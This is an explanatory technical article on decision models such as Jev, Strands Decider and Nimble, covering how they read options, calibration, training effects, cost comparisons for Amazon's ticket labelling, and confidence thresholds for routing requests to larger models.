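### How version 2 reads a request

AWS changed the architecture as well as the base model. Faisal writes that the first version scored each option independently, while v2 first reads the whole context in both directions, so a later detail can change how the model interprets an earlier one. The example of the sister's plan showed this advantage of encoders. Gemma 4 normally processes text forwards, so AWS must have let earlier tokens draw on later ones and trained the model to use them. Google had converted Gemma 2 in a similar way to make T5Gemma.

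If "the whole context" includes the list of options, v2 should be better at scoring an option such as "none of these", because it can take the other options into account. But the order of the list could then affect the answer, so a developer moving from v1 to v2 should test for that again. Reading in both directions also makes it harder to reuse stored results when an agent's record grows, as with e1b.

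Version 2 accepts up to 255 options and scores them all in one forward pass. That is enough for most lists of support queues. A company with 400 queues could ask for the department first and then for the queue within it. The probability of a queue is then

P(queue) = P(department) × P(queue, given the department)

If the model picks the right department 95% of the time and then the right queue 90% of the time, it routes about 86% of tickets correctly. The company also needs two requests instead of one.

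AWS trained v2 specifically for long inputs, according to 杨. Faisal reports that v2's confidence scores are also better calibrated, but gives no Brier scores, so companies can't tell from Faisal's report whether their old thresholds are still safe.

### How much of the improvement comes from the base model

The largest v2 model scores 22.7 points higher on the Decision Index than the largest v1 model, and its larger size could explain part of that gap. The E4B is more informative because it exists in both generations. 杨 reports a clear improvement for the E4B too, which a larger base model can't explain. But AWS changed both the architecture and the training data between generations, so the E4B result doesn't show which change helped.

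The Decision Index from early October gives a rough idea of how much training matters. It scored models on 38 benchmarks, and PyTorchKR lists these results from version 0.2.1:

| Model | Decision Index score |
|---|---|
| Jev | 57.91 |
| Surogate Rune 26B-A4B v3 | 57.44 |
| Decider chat (Gemma 4 31B with only a decoding technique added) | 57.33 |

AWS's v1 26B-A4B scored 48.8, almost nine points below Surogate Rune. Judging by their names, both models probably started from the same Gemma 4 model. If so, the gap probably comes from how each developer adapted it, since the size and base model would be the same.

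Decider chat allows a similar estimate for v2. AWS's v1 26B-A4B scores 48.8, the 31B Gemma model with no decision training scores 57.3, and AWS's v2 31B scores 71.5. On these figures, AWS's new architecture and training added about 14 points to the base model's score, more than half of the total improvement over v1.

This calculation assumes that the scores are comparable. AWS published its figures in November, and by then the index had grown from 70 models to more than 300 entries. If the index's benchmarks or scoring rules also changed, some of the 14 points could come from that change. Running all three models on the same version of the index would remove this uncertainty.

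Because AWS published the v2 training data and scripts, outsiders could separate the remaining causes by training the E4B on the new data twice, once with the old architecture and once with the new one. Comparing those two models would show the effect of the new architecture, and comparing the old-architecture model with AWS's v1 E4B would show the effect of the new data. Training Qwen3.5-2B on the same data would then give a fairer comparison of the base models than any of the published results.

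## Whether an ordinary language model does as well without retraining

To make Strands Decider 2B, Brooker's project removed the head that Qwen3.5-2B uses to predict the next token. But that head already gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A developer can label the three support queues A, B and C in a prompt, ask for one letter, and use the probabilities of those letters to choose a queue. This takes one forward pass and no training.

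*Jev in 25 lines of Python* (Carmo, 2026) does this with Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a third the size of Strands Decider's base model. The prompt describes an email in which payroll asks for a password on a page outside the company.

| Label | Option | Score from the old head | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Legitimate | 26.254 | 0.031 |
| B | Spam | 27.262 | 0.084 |
| C | Phishing | 29.614 | 0.885 |

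The last column is softmax over these three scores, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

The old head may even be the better starting point. In preliminary experiments for *General Decision Models* (2026), replacing the old head's rows for the option labels with a new head lowered accuracy by several points. Unsloth's Qwen3.5-2B also had a new head when it got 1% of bank messages right before training, so that score is little evidence of how well the model could do with its old head.

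Tahir objected that an untrained model's probability for "B" mostly reflects how likely that letter is to come next in the text. This applies mainly to models that have learned only to continue text. A model with instruction tuning has also learned to answer questions, so the letter it is likely to write next is its answer. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, gave the same prompt to Google's Gemma 4 31B with and without instruction tuning. On a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and calibration, the tuned version scored 78.9 and the untuned version 64.0. The tuned version also put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the available letters, so ignoring the rest of the vocabulary discards almost no probability.

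Option order is a more serious problem for untrained readouts such as open-alternative-jev, whose accuracy collapsed when "yes" and "no" changed places. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a correction that needs no training and is related to an older method called content-free calibration. In the older method, the software first sends the prompt with an empty ticket. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because the ticket is empty, the differences can only reflect bias. For the real ticket, the model gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Dividing each probability by its empty-ticket value and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, so the answer changes from A to B. Software can also average over several option orders, but it has to process at least part of the prompt again for each order.

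### Numbers instead of letters

Single letters run out at 26 options. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, an October paper, use numbers, and their method works like this:

1. The prompt contains the state and the options, each on its own line with a number in square brackets. It tells the model to answer with the number alone.
2. The software starts the model's reply with the words "Best answer:" and an opening bracket, so the model's natural next step is to write a number and close the bracket.
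3. The network processes all of this once, and the software stores the results.
4. For each option, the software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that would complete the reply, including the closing bracket.
5. It divides each product by the sum of all of them, so the options' probabilities add up to 1.

The closing bracket matters once there are ten or more options. Qwen's models process numbers one digit at a time, so options 1, 10, 11 and 12 all start with the same token. Suppose a company has twelve queues. The model gives "1" a probability of 0.50 as the first digit and "3" a probability of 0.30. After "1", it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.30 and "2" a probability of 0.55. Queue 1 gets 0.50 × 0.30, or 0.15, and queue 12 gets 0.50 × 0.55, or 0.275. If the bracket is certain to follow "3", queue 3 has the highest probability, 0.30, even though "1" was the most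 likely first digit.

A list of 77 options takes one pass through the prompt and at most three short steps. JevBench questions have at most six options, so one short step is enough.

Because all the options are in the prompt, the model can compare them, which helps with an option such as "none of these". LLM2Jev uses the same Qwen3.5-4B model but asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The project reports 76.2% on JevBench's public questions, five points less than Li and Wagle got without training. The first version of Strands Decider also scored options separately and might have lost accuracy in the same way.

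### A near tie on 231 questions

Li and Wagle tested several systems built on Qwen3.5-4B on JevBench's 231 public questions. SemIf, Theodore Lee's imitation of Jev that came second on JevBench in September, also uses its model without retraining it. It sends the model the state, the question and the options as JSON, asks for one letter, and reads the probability of each letter. The reflex system is fine-tuned with LoRA.

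| System | Training | Correct | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered options | LoRA | 194 | 84.0% | 0.050 |
| Numbered options | none | 188 | 81.4% | 0.057 |
| SemIf | none | 186 | 80.5% | 0.061 |
| Numbered options | all weights | 185 | 80.1% | 0.070 |
| reflex | LoRA | 184 | 79.7% | 0.070 |

The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. An error of 0.057 means an average gap of about six percentage points.

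LoRA fixed 13 of the untrained model's errors and introduced seven new ones, a net gain of six correct answers. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 26% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, but it does report one for the two training methods, where LoRA won by ten questions to one, a significant difference. LoRA therefore looks like the better way to train this model, but the results don't establish that training it is better than leaving it untrained.

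The prompt can matter as much as training. With the same weights, a prompt with numbered options averaged 78.6% on six public benchmarks, while SemIf averaged 75.4%.

These results warrant caution because each training configuration ran only once. Li and Wagle warn that differences of one or two points probably reflect variation between runs. They also chose some of their training data after studying errors on the public JevBench questions. PyTorchKR's summary, *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), points out that the paper has no link to its code.

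The biggest limitation may be that the paper's own system was tested only on public questions. Benchmark Heaven keeps another 308 questions secret, and the paper lists official results on both sets for other systems but not for its own.

| System | Trained for decisions | Public questions | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb-4B | yes | 89.6% | 38.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | yes | 86.6% | 36.7% |
| reflex | yes | 79.2% | 28.2% |
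| SemIf | no | 81.0% | 26.3% |
| open-alternative-jev | no | 74.0% | 24.4% |

Random guessing would get about 29.3% of the secret questions right, give or take five points on a test of this size. SemIf did no better than that, while Jev and Plumb did somewhat better. Six trained systems based on Qwen3.5-4B or its pretrained version, including Plumb and reflex, scored between 28.2% and 38.0%, all above the two untrained ones. SemIf had no decision training and still fell by 55 points, so most of the drop probably comes from the secret questions being harder rather than from developers training on the public ones. Training may therefore matter more on difficult questions than the near tie on the public set suggests.

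### Where training helped and where it hurt

Li and Wagle also trained Qwen3-0.6B. The results below come from training all its weights on 12,000 human-labelled examples from public datasets.

| Test | 0.6B untrained | 0.6B trained | 4B untrained | 4B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages, 77 categories | 22.2% | 60.5% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| JevBench accuracy | 56.7% | 58.0% | 81.4% | 80.1% |
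| JevBench calibration error | 0.278 | 0.118 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

The small model became much better at sorting messages by intent and much better calibrated, but its accuracy on JevBench hardly changed. The larger model improved only at sorting messages. All the training sets included other intent questions, so both models got better at a kind of task they had been trained on.

Training on the wrong mix of examples made the 4B model worse. The first training set had 95,461 examples, about half of them intent questions and none yes-or-no questions. After one pass through it, the model's JevBench accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. The model answered "yes" to 49 of 74 yes-or-no questions, up from 36, although "yes" was correct for only 35. It also gave options such as "none of these" an average probability of 0.010, down from 0.056. Such options were the right answer in only 250 of the training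 examples.

Training on more short examples also made the 4B model worse at long questions. It answered 23 of JevBench's 37 longest questions correctly after training on a mixture of 9,000 short examples, but only 17 after training on 30,000. The final mixture, which included contracts and long articles, brought the score back up to 22. A company that fine-tunes a decision model on short tickets should therefore also test it on any long tickets it receives.

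### What the KL anchor prevents

When a developer trains a language model to choose among numbers, the decision loss compares only valid numbers with one another. It doesn't directly train the text the model writes before or after the number, but that text can still change because the same weights produce it.

Li and Wagle counter this with a KL anchor. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new distribution p has moved from the original p₀:

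KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(w) ln(p₀(w) / p(w))

The sum runs over the tokens w. Suppose that after the closing bracket, the original model ends its reply with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1, while the new model does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if both models had the same probabilities.

Training adds these divergences to the decision loss, multiplied by a weight λ, which the paper recommends setting to 1. The anchor applies to the total probability of the valid numbers, the other tokens' shares of the remaining probability, and the predictions at the start of the reply and just after the answer.

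With λ at 0, which removes the anchor, the 4B model kept writing after its answer on 69 of the 231 JevBench questions. The 0.6B model ran to the 32-token limit on 176 of them, compared with one when the anchor was on. Of its 560 ordinary chat replies, 20 that had previously ended within the limit no longer did, while only two changed the other way. LoRA alone did not prevent this, as 38 replies that had previously ended within the limit no longer did when LoRA was used without the anchor.

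JevBench accuracy barely changed in either model, so the damage would not have shown up on the benchmark. It also could not be seen in Strands Decider 2B, which has no head for writing text. The anchor matters to a developer who wants to use one set of weights for both making decisions and writing replies.

### Separating size from training

Untrained readouts improve quickly with model size. *NOT JEV*, a browser demonstration of SemIf's method, reports how closely three models matched TypeSafe's reference answers on 102 examples. Agreement was 40.7% for a 0.6B model, 63.7% for a 2B model and 84.5% for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 88.3% for Jev.

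Geuter and colleagues measured both effects by testing four models before and after training them with LoRA. They used OpenDecisions, their own set of 2,352 questions, and then checked the models on seven public datasets. "Capability" is the average of a calibration score and an accuracy score that accounts for guessing.

| Model | Capability, untrained | Capability, trained | Public sets, untrained | Public sets, trained |
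|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 | 79.3 | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.4 | 85.0 | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 86.8 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 88.4% | 88.2% |

Jev scored 80.1 on capability and 88.0% on the public sets. The two largest models came close on both measures without training. Training the 4B model raised its capability score by 15.7 points, about as much as replacing it with an untrained model seven or eight times its size.

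Training helped less on the public sets. The 4B model gained eight points, but the three larger models changed by no more than 1.5 points in either direction. OpenDecisions probably favours the trained models, because the team used it to choose training settings and generated some of the training questions with the same code. On this evidence, training is clearly worth doing for a small model, but its value for a large one is doubtful.

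Even the "untrained" results needed some labelled data, which the team used for temperature scaling. Before this scaling, Gemma 4 31B was badly overconfident and its capability was only 72.9. The best temperature for choice questions was 6.0, which reduces a probability of 0.99 for one of two options to 0.68.

Training only a head produced no improvement in the experiments, but training LoRA with the original head fixed worked as well as training both. If the same holds for Strands Decider, its accuracy comes mostly from the changes to the body of the network, and AWS might have done as well with Qwen's original head.

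Nobody has published a comparison of Strands Decider 2B with an untrained readout on the same questions. Brooker reports 168 correct answers on JevBench but doesn't give the total. The total is more likely to be 231 than the 220 hard decisions in the September version, because a developer who runs the benchmark independently has only the public questions. If it is 231, the model's accuracy would be about 73%, well below the 81% that Qwen3.5-4B reached without training.

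This gap wouldn't show that training failed, because the 4B model is twice as large. The untrained 0.6B model got 57% on the public questions, so an untrained 2B model might also get about 73%, though this is a rough guess from two models of different generations. Running the original Qwen3.5-2B on Brooker's questions with numbered options would show how much the training added.

### Reasoning before the decision

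An unmodified model can still write, so it can write out its reasoning before it answers. PostHog, an analytics software company, built *Jeeves* around the idea that reasoning improves decision models like Jev, and the project is open to developers on GitHub. Two of the October papers measured the benefits and drawbacks of such reasoning.

Li and Wagle let Qwen3.5-4B, without retraining, reason for a limited number of tokens. If the model reached the limit, the software stopped it, added "Best answer:" and the opening bracket, and read the probabilities as before.

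| Thinking limit | JevBench accuracy | Median time | Estimated cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 0.2 s | $30 |
| 512 tokens | 84.8% | 15.6 s | $137 |
| 1,024 tokens | 89.2% | 19.6 s | $194 |
| 2,048 tokens | 91.8% | 22.4 s | $287 |
| 4,096 tokens | 94.8% | 27.5 s | $450 |

With a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, the small model matched OpenAI's Sol, which scored 94.4% without reasoning at about $2,477 per million decisions. Limits of 256 tokens or fewer brought no significant gain, because the model spent its first tokens restating the task. The times were measured on unoptimised software, and the last one on a different graphics card, so a production system could be much faster. But each thinking token would still need its own forward pass, and decision models are designed to avoid those extra passes.

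Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain takes less computation. Geuter and colleagues set a confidence threshold for their trained 31B model. When its confidence falls below the threshold, the original model writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the trained model reads them and answers again, and the software combines the two answers. Capability rose from 89.0 to 92.5 when 16.5% of questions went through this step, and to 94.1 when half of them did.

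At the higher setting, the average time per decision rose from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds. Questions that skipped the reasoning still took 58 milliseconds, so the others must have taken about four seconds each. An agent making forty decisions in a row would take about 80 seconds instead of 2.3.

Reasoning doesn't always help when a model's confidence is low. If a ticket really could belong in either of two queues, the right probabilities are close to even, and more reasoning only adds delay.

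PostHog also uses decision models as a filter in front of a larger model. Yoon (2026), in *Not everything needs an LLM*, describes a system that removes personal information from summaries of website visits. A decision model answers two questions about each summary: whether it names a real person, and whether it shows contact details or an ID. If the probability of "yes" is at least 0.4 for either question, Google's Gemini rewrites the summary. In production, 98.7% of summaries skip that step. Asking two narrow questions instead of one broad one cut false alarms by about 90%. The skip rate doesn't measure how much personal information gets through, which a company would also need to check.

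### What a trained model still offers

In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) sent Jev 10,000 requests to work out how it was built. Hume defends the design by arguing that Jev's probabilities come from training against outcomes, whereas a chatbot that writes "90% confident" is only producing likely words. Hume adds that the design lets several questions share one state.

An untrained readout can also have both of these advantages over generating text. It uses the model's internal probabilities instead of a written claim, and software can store any causal model's state for reuse. With temperature scaling, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B had an average calibration error of 0.052 on six public datasets, compared with 0.066 for Jev.

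Training does make answers more consistent. After Li and Wagle trained the 4B model with shuffled options, it chose the same answer in every option order on 90 to 91% of a set of image questions, up from 88%.

The stronger argument for a trained model is its size. On OpenDecisions, a trained 4B model had almost the same capability as an untrained 27B model. At two bytes per parameter, the 4B model needs 8 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and the 27B model needs 54. Strands Decider 2B needs less than 4. This difference can justify training for a company that wants to make decisions on laptops, or to make millions of decisions a day, even if a larger model would do as well without it.

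A company that already runs a large language model on its own servers has less reason to add a second one. It can read option probabilities from its existing model, set a temperature using a few hundred labelled tickets, and compare the results with Strands Decider's on another few hundred. It can also switch to a better base model without waiting for somebody to train a decision version, though it would have to set the temperature again.

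## Two uses: sorting Amazon's tickets and choosing a model for an agent

Amazon was using a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort tickets in what Strands Agents calls "one of the world's biggest internal ticketing systems", a job that a small decision model might do equally well. Two engineers replaced Claude with Strands Decider. AWS has also built decision models into its agent toolkit, where they can choose which language model handles a request. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) lists both jobs among the routine decisions that companies now give to models that generate text.

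### A 98% cut in the cost of labels

Employees use an internal ticketing system to send requests to other teams, such as a report of a faulty server. Labelling attaches a category to each ticket so that software can sort it. Faisal reports AWS's figures, according to which the switch cut the cost of labelling by 98% and made each call 78% faster. If that means 78% less time, a call that took a second now takes 220 milliseconds. The lower cost probably matters more than the speed, because a ticket usually waits far longer than a second for somebody to read it.

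Faisal doesn't name the model or give the number of tickets. The result predates version 2, so the engineers used Strands Decider 2B or one of the first four Gemma 4 models, unless they had an unreleased version. It's unclear from the article whether they fine-tuned the model on Amazon's tickets, or how its accuracy compared with Sonnet's. Fine-tuning would make sense, since a large ticketing system has many tickets that staff have already sorted. But if the engineers fine-tuned the model, another company couldn't expect the same accuracy from the downloaded version.

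AWS says in its post's headline that Amazon saves "millions", which allows a rough estimate of the number of calls. Caylent's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Production* gives Sonnet's list price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a ticket and its instructions take 5,000 tokens and the label takes 20. One call then costs 1.53 cents, and a 98% cut saves 1.50 cents. Saving $2 million would take about 133 million such calls.

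However, Amazon may not have been paying list prices. The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) reports that, under a renegotiated contract, Amazon will start paying Anthropic by the token only in 2027. Amazon's actual savings in 2026 could therefore differ from an estimate based on list prices, and the switch may save more once it pays for every token.

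The ticketing change came after months of concern about such bills. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failed Amazon project that spent $1.8 million on Claude and went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. In the same month, Amazon's chief technology officer described a wider move to cheaper open models, according to *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026).

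A company that runs the model itself pays for a server instead of tokens, so its cost per ticket depends on how busy the server is. In the example, a 98% cut brings the cost down to 0.03 cents per ticket. A server that costs $1 an hour would have to label about 3,300 tickets an hour to match that. At the 65 milliseconds per decision that Brooker measured for Strands Decider 2B, it could label about 55,000. But a company with 100 tickets an hour would pay a cent for each and save only about a third over Sonnet. It could avoid the hourly charge by running the model on a machine it already owns.

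### The saving from a cheaper text model

Sonnet 4.6 was an expensive model for sorting tickets. *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Both prices are one thirtieth of Sonnet 4.6's, so Haiku costs 96.7% less for the same number of tokens, whatever the mix of input and output.

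| Model | Cost of work that costs $1 million with Sonnet 4.6 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $1,000,000 | none |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $667,000 | 33% |
| Haiku 5.5 | $33,000 | 96.7% |
| Strands Decider | $20,000 | 98% |

By this estimate, switching to Haiku would have achieved nearly 99% of the saving, and the engineers would only have had to change the model name in their software. The estimate assumes that the models split text into about the same number of tokens.

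Haiku's accuracy on Amazon's tickets is unknown, but Haiku isn't obviously weaker than the model the engineers replaced. Aleinikov reports that Haiku scores 72.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. Caylent reports that Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of that test. Sorting tickets is a different task and probably an easier one.

Faisal doesn't mention a trial of Haiku or any other cheap text model. Aleinikov's comparison dates from 8 October, so Haiku 5.5 was on sale a month before AWS announced its result, though perhaps not when the engineers made their choice. Without a trial of a cheap model, the 98% mostly measures how much a company can save by no longer using a large model for a small job. Strands Decider still costs 40% less than Haiku in the table, keeps the tickets on Amazon's own machines and returns a probability with each label.

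### What a wrong label costs

A small loss of accuracy could cancel the whole saving. The switch saves 1.5 cents per ticket, or $15,000 per million tickets. Suppose a mislabelled ticket wastes $5 of employees' time before it reaches the right team. If the new model's accuracy is 0.3 percentage points lower, it will send 3,000 more tickets per million to the wrong team, which also costs $15,000.

A company needs many tickets to detect such a small difference. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of tickets, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 21,000 tickets with known answers. Amazon could probably find that many in its records, because a closed ticket normally shows which team dealt with it. A company with fewer tickets would get a less precise estimate.

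Checking the new model against the old one's labels is easier but less informative. If Sonnet is right on 90% of tickets and Strands Decider agrees with it on 95%, Strands Decider's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% (if Sonnet is right every time they disagree) to 95% (if Strands Decider is).

### How the Strands toolkit chooses a model

An agent's developer can also use a decision model to avoid paying for a large language model on every request. In the Strands Agents toolkit, a component called ModelRouter holds a list of language models, the candidates, and a "strategy" chooses among them. One strategy, ClassifierStrategy, leaves the choice to a classifier, which can be an ordinary language model or a decision model. Strands Agents' *strands.models.routing.classifier_strategy*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, describes the procedure:

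1. The developer lists the candidates, each with an optional name and description. The documentation's example has a fast model for "short factual requests" and a strong one for "multi-step design work".
2. When a request arrives, the software collects the user's latest message, the agent's written instructions and the information about the candidates.
3. It gives each candidate a neutral key: c0, c1 and so on.
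4. It sends the classifier one closed question, which contains the toolkit's fixed rules followed by the developer's routing policy. The default policy goes by how complex the request is.
5. The classifier returns one key, and the agent uses that model.

If there is only one candidate, the software skips the question.

The neutral keys let the software match the answer to a model even if two candidates have the same name or no name at all. Names can still influence the choice, because the classifier also receives them. Calling one candidate "premium", for example, could make the classifier choose it more often.

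ClassifierStrategy also limits how many characters it copies from the user's message and the agent's instructions, so the decision is quick and takes little computation even when a user pastes in a long document. It never shortens the candidates' descriptions, because a missing description could distort every later choice. If the descriptions exceed their limit, the software reports an error.

Leaving out the earlier conversation can cause mistakes. Suppose a user spends ten minutes working out a database design with an agent and then writes, "Now do the same for the other three." On its own, that message looks like a short, simple request, and the classifier may send it to the fast model. Strands Agents' *strands.models.routing.strategy*, the page on writing custom strategies, recommends that strategies that need a lot of compute examine the latest turn rather than the whole conversation.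 A decision model needs little enough compute that a developer could write a strategy that includes the last few messages.

The classifier may also receive private information. Strands Agents warns that text sent to the classifier goes to the company that provides it and must not contain secrets. Strands Decider can run on the developer's own machine, which avoids sending the text to another company, but any logs of the requests still need protection.

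### When the classifier fails

If the classifier produces an error, returns a key that isn't on the list or takes longer than 30 seconds, ClassifierStrategy logs a warning and makes no choice. ModelRouter then uses the first model on the list, candidate zero.

The order of the list therefore determines what happens when the classifier fails. In the documentation's example, the faster, weaker model comes first, so it would receive every request for multi-step design work. With the stronger model first, the answers would stay good but the bill would rise. In both cases the agent would keep replying, and the only direct sign of trouble would be the warnings in the log. A developer should set up an alert for when those warnings become frequent.

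Thirty seconds is also a long time to wait for a decision that normally takes a fraction of a second. A developer using a small decision model could set the limit to one second, so that users would barely notice a failure.

ClassifierStrategy chooses a language model only once, before the agent's first model call. If the chosen model fails, for instance because its provider is offline, the strategy doesn't switch to another candidate, and the error reaches the application. To switch models after a failure, a developer has to combine ClassifierStrategy with the toolkit's FallbackStrategy. Choosing only once also prevents an agent from moving to the stronger model partway through a request that turns out to be harder than it looked.

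### AWS's routing test

Faisal reports a test in which Strands Decider sent each task either to Haiku 5.5 or to the larger Sonnet 5.5. The combination cost 44% as much as using Sonnet for everything and solved 94% as many tasks.

The prices show roughly how often Strands Decider chose Sonnet. Haiku 5.5 costs one twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, according to Aleinikov. If a task takes the same number of tokens with either model and the routing itself costs almost nothing, then for a share f of tasks sent to Sonnet:

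f + (1 − f)/20 = 0.44

This gives f = 0.41, so Sonnet handled about two tasks in five.

Faisal doesn't report how many tasks Haiku would have solved alone, so we can't tell whether Strands Decider chose well. Suppose a program picked 41% of tasks at random for Sonnet and sent the rest to Haiku. If Haiku alone solves 90% as many tasks as Sonnet, the random program solves 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.90, or 94% as many, and Strands Decider added nothing. If Haiku alone solves 70% as many, the random program solves 82% as many, and Strands Decider's choices added 12 percentage points.

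The lost tasks may also matter more than they seem to from the percentages. Suppose Sonnet solves 100 tasks for $100, while routing solves 94 for $44. The six extra tasks Sonnet solves then cost $56, or about $9.33 each. Using Sonnet throughout is the better choice only if a solved task is worth more than that to the company.

When software can detect failure, for example by running tests on the code an agent has written, the program can instead try Haiku first and repeat the task with Sonnet only if Haiku fails. If Haiku costs h, Sonnet costs s and Haiku succeeds with probability q, this costs h + (1 − q)s on average, compared with s for going straight to Sonnet. Trying Haiku first is cheaper whenever q is greater than h/s, which is one in twenty at these prices. A decision model would save little money in that case, though it could still save the time spent on failed attempts.

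AWS has since brought model routing to Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies. Kelly (2026) reported this on 1 December in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*.

### When to ask a larger model

ClassifierStrategy has no setting for a confidence threshold. The classifier must choose one key, so a choice made with 51% confidence has the same effect as one made with 99%. A developer who wants uncertain decisions to go to a larger model has to write that rule.

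The right threshold depends on two costs. Let p be the probability that the small model's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of escalation. If the program acts on the small model's answer, the expected cost of mistakes is (1 − p)L. If it escalates and the larger model is always right, the cost is c. The program should act alone when

(1 − p)L < c

or, after rearranging,

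p > 1 − c/L

If escalation costs 2 cents and a wrong decision costs 10 cents, the threshold is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.80. The threshold rises to 0.99 if a wrong decision costs $2. The double-charged customer's ticket has a probability of 0.665 for billing, so it should go to the larger model in both cases. If a mistake costs less than 2 cents, the program should never escalate.

Larger models also make mistakes. If the larger model is wrong with probability e, escalation costs c + eL, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/L.

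| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if the larger model is always right | Threshold if it is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| $0.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| $2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| $20 | 0.999 | 0.949 |

In the last column, the threshold never goes above 0.95, however much a mistake costs, because above that confidence the small model is more likely to be right than the larger model, which is wrong 5% of the time. That 5% has to be the larger model's error rate on the tickets it would receive. Those are the tickets on which the small model had low confidence, so the rate will probably be higher than on ordinary tickets.

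Escalation saves money if the small model's mistakes are mostly among its low-confidence answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Padman, 2026) tested this by having Jev assess AI-written answers and comparing it with sixteen other automated judges. On ordinary preferences and on factual claims with evidence supplied, Jev came within three percentage points of the strongest judge for 0.36% of the fee. On several benchmarks, the gap was mostly in decisions where Jev had low confidence. Accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to the stronger judge kept 99% of that judge's accuracy at a lower cost. For example, if a fifth of the decisions went to the stronger judge, the total fee would be about 20.4% of what it would charge to make them all.

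Jev fell further behind when it had to check a derivation or reject a long but wrong answer. A threshold helps in these cases only if the model's confidence drops along with its accuracy.

*LLM Judges for Identity Resolution at 4x Lower Cost* describes how Hightouch, a marketing software company, works out whether two customer records belong to the same person, a task called identity resolution. Hightouch combined Jev with Claude Opus, a more expensive model from Anthropic, and matched the accuracy of a frontier model at less than a quarter of the cost. If Opus costs about the same for each case, it can have handled no more than a quarter of them.

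Sometimes escalation isn't realistic. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes a queue of 9,081 uncertain product matches that human reviewers were never going to clear. Jev went through them in 13 minutes for 32 cents and judged about a fifth of them good enough to publish. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 150 hours. Without Jev, the matches would have stayed unpublished, so the useful comparison is between the harm of publishing a wrong match and the harm of leaving out a right one.

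### Why one threshold may not work everywhere

The escalation rule assumes the model's probability is its true chance of being right. Suppose a wrong decision costs $2 and the program acts without escalating on 10,000 tickets for which the model gives probabilities of about 0.995. If the model is right on only 90% of them, the mistakes cost $2,000, whereas escalating every ticket would have cost $200. Underconfidence also wastes money, but usually less. If a mistake costs 10 cents and the model gives a probability of 0.75 for each of 10,000 tickets but is right on 95% of them, the program spends $200 on escalation to avoid $50 of mistakes.

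Calibration also differs between models, so a threshold that works for one may be unsafe for another. On JevBench, Benchmark Heaven gave Bespoke Nimble 9B a calibration score of 65 and Jev a score of 83.

Probabilities may also not be comparable between two questions put to the same model. Loomcycle, a software platform for agents, uses a decision model called Nimble, which may be the one Benchmark Heaven tested. Loomcycle's *A model that cannot say the wrong word* (Gubsky, 2026) warns that a probability of 0.8 on one question does not mean the same confidence as 0.8 on another. It advises developers to compare probabilities only within one answer, and to measure the results before using them to allow or block an action.

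An ordinary calibration test can miss this. Suppose a model often gives a probability of 0.82 to its answers about a ticket's urgency and about which team should take it. It is right 97% of the time on urgency and 67% on the team. With equal numbers of each, it is right 82% of the time overall, so it seems perfectly calibrated. But if a mistake costs 10 cents and escalating costs 2, the program acts on both kinds of answer without escalating. Mistakes then cost an average of 0.3 cents per urgency answer and 3.3 cents per team answer, so it would cost less to escalate the team answers.

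Loomcycle's success with Nimble is consistent with the warning. Loomcycle's agents search their stored records, and a reranker then puts the most relevant ones first. The old reranker was a language model that wrote out the new order, but it occasionally named records that weren't on the list or replied with a summary. Loomcycle replaced it with Nimble and measured recall at five, the share of relevant records that appear in the top five. On LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, recall rose from 0.588 to 0.740. On ConditionalQA, another test, recall was nearly the same for both, 0.944 against 0.935, but Nimble took about a third as long.

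Reranking depends only on the order of the records within one search. If Nimble gave three records 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the order would be correct, but a program that acted on every record above 0.75 would be wrong more often than right. So good reranking results are not evidence that a fixed threshold is safe. They also don't prove that avoiding text caused the improvement, because Loomcycle changed both the model and the form of the answer.

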